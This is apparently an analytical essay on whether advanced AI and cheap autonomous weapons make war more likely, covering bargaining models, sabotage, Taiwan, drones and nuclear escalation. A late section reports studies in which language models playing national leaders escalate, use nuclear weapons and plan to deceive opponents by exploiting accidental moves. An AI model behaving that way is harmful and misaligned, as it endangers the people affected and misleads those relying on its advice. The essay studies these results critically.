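A state that is growing stronger has a commitment problem because it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. A two-period version of Fearon's model shows how this can lead to war. In each period, two states divide a prize worth 1. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both prizes. The declining state wins with probability $p_1$ if it fights in the first period and $p_2$ if it fights in the second.

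Fighting now is worth $2p_1$ to the declining state. To prevent a war, the rising state can give it the whole of the first prize. In the second period, however, the rising state will offer only what its rival could expect to win by fighting, which is $p_2$. The declining state therefore fights if

$$2p_1 > 1 + p_2$$

Here are two examples in which it has an 80% chance of winning now:

| Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Value of the best deal | Choice |
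|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Fight |

In the second example, the declining state would accept a deal if it could count on getting 0.6 in the second period. The rising state might promise that, but once it was stronger, it would have no reason to give more than 0.5.

The declining state may fight even if it never expects to be invaded. Fearon points out that it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

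The two-period case assumes that both states know the odds, value the two periods equally and can hand over the whole prize. It also ignores losses from fighting. If war destroyed a tenth of everything at stake, then in the second example war would be worth 1.44 to the declining state and the best deal 1.45, so it would narrowly prefer the deal.

### Why speed matters

The same loss of power can be peaceful if it happens slowly. Suppose the states divide a prize worth 1 every year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps all the prizes that remain. With $n$ years left, the declining state fights if

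$$n\,p_1 > 1 + (n-1)\,p_2$$

where $p_2$ is now its chance of winning next year. With an 80% chance this year, war is worth 8. If the declining state loses two percentage points a year, the best deal is worth 1 + 9 × 0.78 = 8.02, so it accepts. Over the decade it loses 18 points. If it lost all 18 points in the first year, the best deal would be worth only 1 + 9 × 0.62 = 6.58, and it would fight.

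In the slow version, the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small loss as it happens, but in the fast version it has only one year to compensate for nine years of losses and doesn't have enough to offer. A technology explosion would make this problem worse if it changed the balance of power faster than governments could renegotiate.

How much war destroys also matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) considers a single shift in power between states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a share $d$ of what is at stake, the declining state prefers to fight when its loss of power $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta(1-d) > d$. This is true even if the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

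| Share that war destroys | Shift in power needed for war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than about 11 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% | About 43 |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

In this model, a state would never start a war that it expected to destroy half of what it was fighting over. But even a small shift in power could make sabotage worthwhile if the state expected to lose little by it.

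### The historical record

Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." If Taylor was right, fear of decline was a very common cause of these wars, but testing the theory also requires counting the shifts in power that passed peacefully. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century without a war. It also had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although it knew that its monopoly would end.

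Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits the theory better. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, cites it as a case in which desperation led a state into a disastrous war. Under the formula, if a state expects to have no chance of winning next year and ten years are at stake, it will fight now if its current chance of winning is above 10%, as long as it ignores the cost.

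Powell uses the 1930s to show that learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly confident that no concession they could accept would be enough.

It is also hard to explain long wars by private information, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Commitment problems may explain some of these, since a rebel group that disarms can't enforce the peace terms. All these cases make the theory plausible, but we can't tell from them how often a rapid shift in power leads to war.

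### What AI might change

Whether AI creates such a shift depends partly on how suddenly it improves. Pruet and colleagues imagine a country that is permanently behind a rival in AI and can either attack the rival's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country has little reason to attack because it can tolerate the result of waiting, but if AI quickly gives the rival a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than a war. They add that a government is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond, even if that belief is wrong.

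*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive advantage. Treaties work partly because other countries can punish anyone who breaks them, and nobody could punish a country that far ahead, so its rivals would have to rely on its goodwill.

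Fearon himself is much less worried about AI. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, he argues that nuclear weapons have weakened the link between wealth and military power. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it. If nuclear weapons will still protect a country in ten years, it has less reason to go to war now over a rival's growth.

Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly expected a rival's AI to make its own nuclear weapons useless. He therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate the military benefits of AGI. He doubts this would achieve much, because AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate those benefits to investors.

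### Is haste or delay more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments would know that something powerful was coming but could not tell how close their rivals were, because they can't count AI progress the way they count missiles. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more open progress would shorten the uncertain period. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade.

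Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks haste is the danger. He writes that in 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He expects governments to take similar risks. The Cold War rivals took a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build regular contact between their militaries, but AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was close to an unstoppable cyber weapon might strike on incomplete evidence.

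Kreps is mainly concerned with private information and Brundage with the commitment problem. Greater openness could prevent a war caused by one side underestimating the other. It would not help in the two-period case, where both states know the odds and still fight. It could even make a government more willing to attack by showing it how far behind it is.

Most of the benefits Kreps describes also come from openness rather than speed. She assumes governments can observe things like test results and the size of training runs. They could do that in a slower race too, and probably more easily, because competitors in a close race have more to hide.

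Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timelines. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts of Lifland and his colleagues in late 2026 are much closer to Brundage's. If they are right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would gain little while making the shift in power more abrupt. Brundage therefore has the stronger case, though Kreps's argument would be stronger if AGI were still decades away.

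Uncertainty can also restrain governments. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time. A country that did get ahead would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last, so it would have less reason to risk a drastic move.

### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

A country that feared a rival's AI might try to damage it without starting a full war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any AI project that seemed close to giving one country dominance, perhaps starting with cyber attacks and going as far as bombing data centres. The three hope this threat will deter every country from seeking dominance, and call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

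Mueller lists many possible targets, including chip factories, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. Small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. The United States would know who fired missiles at its data centres, but it might never discover who corrupted a training run. Even a threat to respond in kind might fail, because a country that is losing the race may be happy to see both programmes damaged.

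It is less clear that sabotage would work. If the leader were a year ahead and an attack delayed it by three months, it would still be nine months ahead and would probably guard its computers more carefully afterward. Developers can also keep copies of a model's files in several places. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might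 take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

China might also prefer to let the United States win the AI race. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could plan to copy American AI and put it to better use, in which case spying would help them more than sabotage. The leading country could also attack to stop others from catching up.

Given these arguments, covert sabotage is much more likely than a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI. Sabotage is cheap, and victims of cyber attacks have rarely retaliated forcefully. But if a country discovered that a rival had wrecked its most important AI project, it might respond with more than a cyber attack of its own.

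Governments can make preventive attacks less attractive by protecting their AI programmes, threatening to retaliate or reassuring their rivals. Mueller points out that these aims can conflict. For example, a country that reassured its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack could not also protect them. Spare capacity and better ways of identifying attackers have few such drawbacks, since neither threatens anyone else.

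### The place of Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's most advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Taiwan's chip factories also make the dispute harder to settle. Powell describes a kind of commitment problem in which the thing in dispute affects future power, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938. A country that gives way makes its opponent stronger, and the opponent can then demand more. If China gained control of the factories in working order, it could build more AI and bargain from a stronger position.

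China might also attack or blockade Taiwan to slow American AI. This would be a clumsy method, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. Most of the damage would come over several years, as the United States went without newer chips, so an attack or blockade makes little sense for a government that expects a rival to reach AGI within months. Chip factories in other countries would reduce the damage further. If a war began for other reasons, however, Mueller thinks either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it.

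### How AI could help to keep the peace

Rendall and colleagues also describe ways AI could make war less likely. One is economic growth, which could ease tensions and remove some of the scarcity that countries fight over. In the two-period model, though, growth can have the opposite effect. With an 80% chance of winning now and 70% later, the declining state accepts a deal when the second prize is worth 1. If growth raises the value of that prize to 10, war is worth 8.8 to the declining state and the best deal is worth 8, so it fights.

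Growth looks more helpful for preventing war if leaders care less about extra wealth once they are rich. If growth made the prize ten times larger, a tenth of it would be worth as much as the whole original prize, and a leader who was sure of getting that tenth might see little reason to gamble on a war. This argument is good for food or energy but less convincing for influence over other countries, which one government can gain only if another loses it.

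Better information could prevent wars that start by misjudgement. Kreps proposes that rival governments run their own AI simulations of crises but agree on how to test them, so that their forecasts become more alike. She accepts that the models' mistakes could build up over a long chain of decisions. Mueller expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they have many causes and there have been few wars to learn from.

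AI could also help countries check that others are keeping an agreement. Brundage thinks inspectors could start with computing power, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. They would have to find out where the chips were and how they were being used, perhaps using special hardware that reports on a model without revealing how it works. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic because civilian and military AI look so similar that inspections would have to be intrusive, and could expose the secrets each side most wants to protect.

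Inspections could be useful even if they missed some chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000. A training run that would take a month on all the chips would take about 20 months on the hidden 50,000. This would slow secret progress and give other countries more time to notice it and renegotiate.

The most direct remedy would be a promise that the stronger country could not break. The LessWrong essay suggests using AI to detect whether leaders are lying about their intentions, or building AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. A lie detector would reveal only what a leader intends today, and the next leader might want something else. An AI that refused would be a stronger guarantee, but rivals would need to know that its owner had not secretly retrained it or built another. Rendall and colleagues add that countries could also use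 binding commitments to make threats.

A rising state can also give away some of its future strength. Fearon notes that, similarly, European powers that gained territory used to compensate their rivals. The leader in AI could share chips or models, or develop them jointly with other countries. In the two-period case, raising the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 would be enough to prevent war. Once the other country has the chips, it no longer depends on the leader's goodwill, though it could also use them to prepare an attack.

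## Would cheap and fast weapons cause more small wars and accidental escalation?

Governments start preventive wars deliberately, because they fear decline, but new weapons could also lead to wars that nobody planned. Attacks might become so cheap that governments order many more of them, or automated weapons might react to each other before anyone can intervene.

### How often wars happen

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps the best-known count of armed conflicts. It includes a conflict in any year when the fighting kills at least 25 people, and calls it a war if at least 1,000 die in battle. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in records going back to 1946. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. Eight conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023.

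| Type of violence in 2025 | Number of conflicts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A state on at least one side | 65 | About 153,600 |
| Between armed groups, such as drug cartels | 75 | About 14,500 |
| One-sided attacks on civilians | – | About 76,500 |
| Total | – | About 244,600 |

These totals are uncertain by at least several per cent. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the total above 255,000, using the same programme's data.

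Total deaths rose by about 58,000, from about 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Massacres of civilians can account for the whole increase, because deaths from one-sided attacks more than quintupled, rising by over 61,000. The main cause was the killing in El Fasher, a Sudanese city that a paramilitary force captured in 2025. Those massacres did not depend on advanced technology.

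The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that humanity is becoming less violent and wars rarer. Semafor notes that anthropologists dispute this. The recent figures don't refute him, because he was writing about much longer periods, and organised violence in 2025 still killed only about 3 people in every 100,000. But the absence of another world war since 1945 is weaker evidence for him than it seems. If world wars started at random, at an average rate of one per century, the chance of none in 80 years would be

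$$e^{-0.8} \approx 45\%$$

At two per century, it would still be about 20%. A long peace could therefore be partly luck.

The data are even weaker evidence about the role of technology. The number of conflicts between states rose while cheap drones were spreading, but UCDP's counts do not show why each conflict began. The eight conflicts also weren't independent of one another, since PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, links several of them to a single regional confrontation involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. And a government could send drones across a border every week without appearing in the count, as long as few people died. If drones mainly cause small clashes, many of those clashes would be missing from this dataset.

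### Does sparing soldiers make war easier to start?

Leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers lose less political support when they fight, so they may use force in disputes they would otherwise leave alone.

In Fearon's bargaining example from the previous section, A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion. A would accept as little as $50 billion of it, and B would give up as much as $70 billion. If drones cut A's cost of war from $10 billion to $2 billion, A will demand at least $58 billion. B would still give up that much, so they can make a deal, and the lower cost of war does not cause a war by itself.

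Cheaper war does leave less room for mistakes. Suppose B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is only 45%, when it is really 60%. B will then offer at most $55 billion. A would have accepted that when war was expensive, but would now rather fight.

Some evidence suggests that people think this way. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But it also cites research suggesting that voters care less about casualties than about a war's aim and the chance of winning. If so, leaders would gain less politically from using machines.

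Machines also protect soldiers only if the enemy can't reach those soldiers in some other way. Russia and Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones and still lose thousands of soldiers a month. The argument about casualties is therefore most convincing for limited strikes on an opponent that can't hit back hard, and much less convincing for an invasion, because soldiers eventually have to occupy the territory.

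### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Drones could also make crises less dangerous, because a government that loses one has less reason to retaliate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump explained his restraint partly by saying, "We had nobody in the drone."

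These incidents differed in other ways too, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane flying over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

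All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance of exactly this split would be one in 35. The discussions also differed. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while a player whose team had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?"

The teams that lost drones worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. One team threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again.

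Seven teams is a small sample, and they played against a script rather than a live opponent. The players were also military planners, not elected leaders who answer to voters. The crew always died, so the teams may have been reacting to the deaths rather than to the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a survey of 158 American military officers. On average, they wanted a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued or captured. The type of aircraft therefore seems to matter on its own, at least to American officers.

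### Does restraint make up for readier use?

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to cause more clashes but milder ones. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report of a talk about his book, describes the extra clashes as a moral hazard, because leaders take more risks when their own people aren't in danger. The other side may take more risks too. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft.

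Whether the total danger rises depends on how strong each effect is. These invented figures describe one year of reconnaissance flights near a hostile border:

| | Flights | Share shot down | Aircraft lost | Chance that a loss leads to serious fighting | Expected serious clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Drones, strong restraint | 400 | 3% | 12 | 0.5% | 0.06 |
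| Drones, weaker restraint | 400 | 3% | 12 | 1% | 0.12 |

In this example, drones reduce the danger only if each loss is at least 12 times less likely to lead to serious fighting than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The wargames suggest a large difference between the two, but seven games are too few to show whether it is that large. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones to spare. Cheaper production should reduce this risk, since a country that can replace a drone within days has less reason to retaliate.

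His experiments involved an unarmed drone, and his argument does not apply to the people a drone attacks. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. So drones probably make spying and patrols safer for both sides, but there is little reason to expect them to make armed attacks safer.

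### Civil wars, armed groups and drone incursions

In 2025, 57 of the 65 conflicts that UCDP counted were fought within countries, between a government and rebels. Cheap weapons help rebels by letting them bomb an army base without an air force. Rebels in Myanmar used commercial drones this way in a large offensive in October 2023. The army then acquired more drones and jammers and later recovered some territory. If both sides can adapt like this, drones may make civil wars longer without making either side much more likely to win.

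Some scholars think drones could also lead states to restart conflicts that had been quiet for years, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. A government that could replace soldiers with machines would depend less on its army's loyalty. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but an autonomous drone would fire when ordered unless someone had designed it not to.

Fighting between armed groups has become less deadly while drones have spread. It killed about 14,500 people in 2025, the fewest since 2013, and DW reports a notable drop in killings between Mexican drug cartels. The decline is weak evidence that drones are harmless when these groups use them, because a truce between two cartels can change the total more than a new weapon does. But it is evidence against the idea that cheap drones have already caused a general surge in this kind of violence.

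Drones are also useful for sabotage and testing a rival's defences. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, but nobody attacked Russia. Twenty crewed bombers would surely have caused a much more serious crisis. Later that month, drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours, and Danish officials could not immediately say who had flown them. Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Space Daily. A government with this milder option may send drones instead of a bomber, but it may also send them when it would otherwise have done nothing.

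### When machines respond to machines

In each of these incidents, people had time to decide how to respond. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) describes a danger that American writers call "hyperwar" and Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". If combat becomes too fast for people to follow, armies may have to let machines control it, and a small mistake could become a large battle before anyone can stop it. Even if no army wants this, each may automate and cut its testing short because it fears that its rival will automate.

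Suppose two countries' automated systems each respond to an attack with $k$ times the force they received. The $n$th response is then $k^n$ times as strong as the original attack. If $k$ is 1.2, the twentieth response is about 38 times as strong. At 30 seconds per response, reaching that point takes ten minutes. If people made each decision and took an hour each time, it would take 20 hours, and the two governments would have time to talk. If $k$ were 0.8, the fighting would fade away at either speed. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when the systems tend to respond with more force than they received.

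Something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 the main American share indexes fell by several per cent within minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. An automated program was selling a very large number of futures contracts, and high-speed trading programs began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. The exchange's software then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

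War is more dangerous than the comparison with automated trading suggests, because no exchange can stop everyone at once and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. But it is safer in other ways. Trading programs respond in milliseconds, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to travel 20 kilometres. Weapons also run out, and an army can automate the defence of a ship without automating the decision to bomb a port. Cyber operations are closer to the financial case because they involve no travel time.

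An incident in November 2022 shows how useful it can be to delay a response. A missile killed two people in a Polish village, and early reports blamed Russia. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. A system programmed to respond immediately to any strike on Polish territory might have attacked the wrong country.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, doubts that armies would build such a system. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) is mainly about nuclear forces, but several of its arguments also apply to conventional ones. He argues that armies want weapons that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Tired or angry people also make deadly mistakes, and faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Horowitz acknowledges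 that there isn't yet enough evidence to decide between these arguments and the more pessimistic ones.

He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until experience teaches them what it can do. But if research sped up so much that an army replaced its software every few months, the army might never get past trusting it too much, because its experience would always be with the previous version.

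### Language models in simulated crises

CNAS argued in 2021 that machines could not follow a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." Today's language models can interpret that sentence easily. Researchers have studied how such models would act in a crisis by having them play national leaders.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first such experiments. Copies of one model governed eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, often suddenly. Even with no initial conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21%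 of actions or less for every model except a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which chose them about 7% of the time. The researchers called the work a proof of concept, and the models tested are now long out of date.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's models with 214 national security experts in a crisis game. The experts, in 48 teams, and the models played separately through a scenario in which an American AI weapon misfires near Taiwan and causes casualties among Chinese militia at sea. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The models also acted much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

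Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported the most alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players secretly chose a move from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats only about a quarter of the time.

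Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario, but the result matters because fast weapons would give real leaders and their AI advisers less time to decide.

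Payne's rules also encouraged escalation. The player who chose the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they may simply have learned that escalating helped them win. A real leader would probably not consider it a victory to gain a province but lose a city.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed this incentive by asking eight models standalone multiple-choice questions about what a country should do, with no opponent and no score. In 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers.

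| | Setting | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations, 14 turns | At most 0.21% of actions by models with safety training |
| Payne | Two rivals, about 16 turns on average | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision at a time | Under 2% of answers |

Part of this difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, a 16-turn game would contain 32 such decisions, and the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be

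$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%$$

That is still only half of Payne's figure. His rules, his scenarios and how players react to each other presumably explain much of the rest.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which Jensen and colleagues also discuss, reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, and that difference is harder to justify.

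These experiments cannot predict how often AI would start a war, because no government has proposed letting a language model make such decisions and small changes to the rules or wording can change the results. They are more useful for judging language models as advisers. A model that gives a different answer when someone repeats the question, or becomes far more aggressive when time is short, is a poor adviser in a crisis, even if its average answer is sensible.

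### Human approval, hotlines and agreed rules

The simplest safeguard is to require a person to approve each attack, but this works only if the person has time to think. If one operator supervises 100 drones and each needs approval for an attack once every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds per decision and will probably approve nearly everything. Horowitz also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop looking for its mistakes.

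Armies could reduce the number of decisions people must make by automating only some actions. Shooting down an incoming missile does little to escalate a conflict, and a person may be too slow to do it. A strike on the base that launched the missile is far more likely to escalate the conflict, and it can usually wait for a person to approve it. Requiring approval only for strikes of that kind would give people more time for each decision.

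Armies could also copy the pause that helped end the 2010 crash, by programming weapons to stop after a certain number of shots or when they reach a border. A country might benefit from doing this even if its rival did not do the same. Suppose the rival's systems respond with 1.5 times the force they receive, and the first country's with 0.6 times. Each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.9, so the fighting dies down. But the rival could exploit this restraint, as the other models exploited GPT-5.2's in Payne's games without deadlines.

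Agreements between governments are still modest. Horowitz notes that sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. He suggests adding an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on a 1972 agreement about encounters between American and Soviet ships. It would give armed forces a regular way to share information about where they are using autonomous systems.

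Enforcement would be difficult. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong with a drone, its owner could install different software the next day. Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. If two countries agreed to keep armed drones 20 kilometres from a border, for example, each could see on radar whether the other was complying.

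A hotline would help most after an accident. Payne simulated accidents in his games by sometimes replacing a player's nuclear move with a more aggressive one. Only that player was told that the move was unintended, and some models planned to exploit the mistake by letting their opponent think they were reckless. A real government might be just as tempted to exploit an accident, or it might tell the truth and not be believed. It would be more convincing if it could quickly share the weapon's records and ground similar weapons while both sides investigated.

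## Could a non-nuclear war turn nuclear more easily?

Hotlines matter most between countries with nuclear weapons, because a conventional war between them could turn nuclear in several ways. The losing side might threaten to use nuclear weapons, or conventional strikes might hit its nuclear forces. Hackers might break into the systems that control those forces. A government might also fear that new sensors and missile defences will soon leave it unable to retaliate. Faster research probably adds most to that fear, whether or not the sensors and defences would work.

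### Invading a nuclear-armed state

Fearon's example of North Korea shows why even an overwhelming conventional lead would not make invasion safe. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's. Before 1945, a country in its position would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a strong ally. Now, even if an invader's drones defeated its army, North Korea could still use nuclear weapons to destroy some of the invader's cities.

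Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually wins. He thinks an intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as its strength.

A simple model shows why. Suppose backing down would cost a government $S$ and a nuclear war would cost it $D$. If it expects its opponent to give way unless nuclear war breaks out first, it will stand firm as long as the chance of nuclear war is below

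$$p^{*} = \frac{S}{D}$$

Here are some invented figures for an invasion that would overthrow the defending government:

| | Cost of backing down | Cost of nuclear war | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending government | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| Invader | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Invader with good missile defences | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The formula does not include the size of each army, so a better army would not help the invader. Missile defences would help by reducing the harm the invader expects from nuclear war, but in this example the invader would still back down first. In reality neither side knows the other's limit, and both may keep bidding until a nuclear war starts.

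Russia's war in Ukraine offers a partial test. In September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking territory, President Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons and said he was not bluffing. Two months later, Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson without using them. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. This is consistent with Fearon's argument, because he accepts that countries can fight a nuclear power over territory it does not consider vital, and Ukraine had taken a strip of borderland and was not marching on Moscow. A government facing overthrow would have far more reason to carry out its nuclear threats.

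Horowitz describes the worry that AI could make conventional war so fast that a country loses before its leaders have time to think about nuclear weapons. To avoid this, leaders might let local commanders decide when to launch. But he also points out that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and that a country can lose its army and keep its nuclear deterrent. This is more reassuring about submarines at sea than about short-range nuclear missiles like those Pakistan has built to stop an Indian invasion, because advancing troops could capture the missiles.

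### Small wars between nuclear powers

If nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous, they may make smaller wars safer to start. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists it among the Cold War ideas that still help in thinking about AI. If two governments are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, either can attack a border post without much fear of escalation. A weaker country may also start a limited war because it expects a stronger rival to be too afraid of nuclear war to hit back hard.

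India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had secretly crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near Kargil, above a road that supplied Indian forces. India spent about two months driving them out, and roughly a thousand soldiers died. India ordered its air force not to cross the line, although this made the posts harder to bomb. Pakistan withdrew in July 1999 under American pressure.

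Pakistan seems to have counted on India's fear of escalation, as the paradox predicts. But the two countries had already fought three wars before either had a nuclear arsenal, so they could go to war without one. The 1971 war was also far larger than Kargil and split Pakistan in two. Kargil is therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons keep wars small than that they cause wars.

The limits had loosened by 2025. In April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked nine sites across the border. The two countries fought for four days with jets, missiles and many drones, and India struck deeper into Pakistan than it had since 1971. One target was Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body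 that decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister then denied that there would be one. A ceasefire followed the same day.

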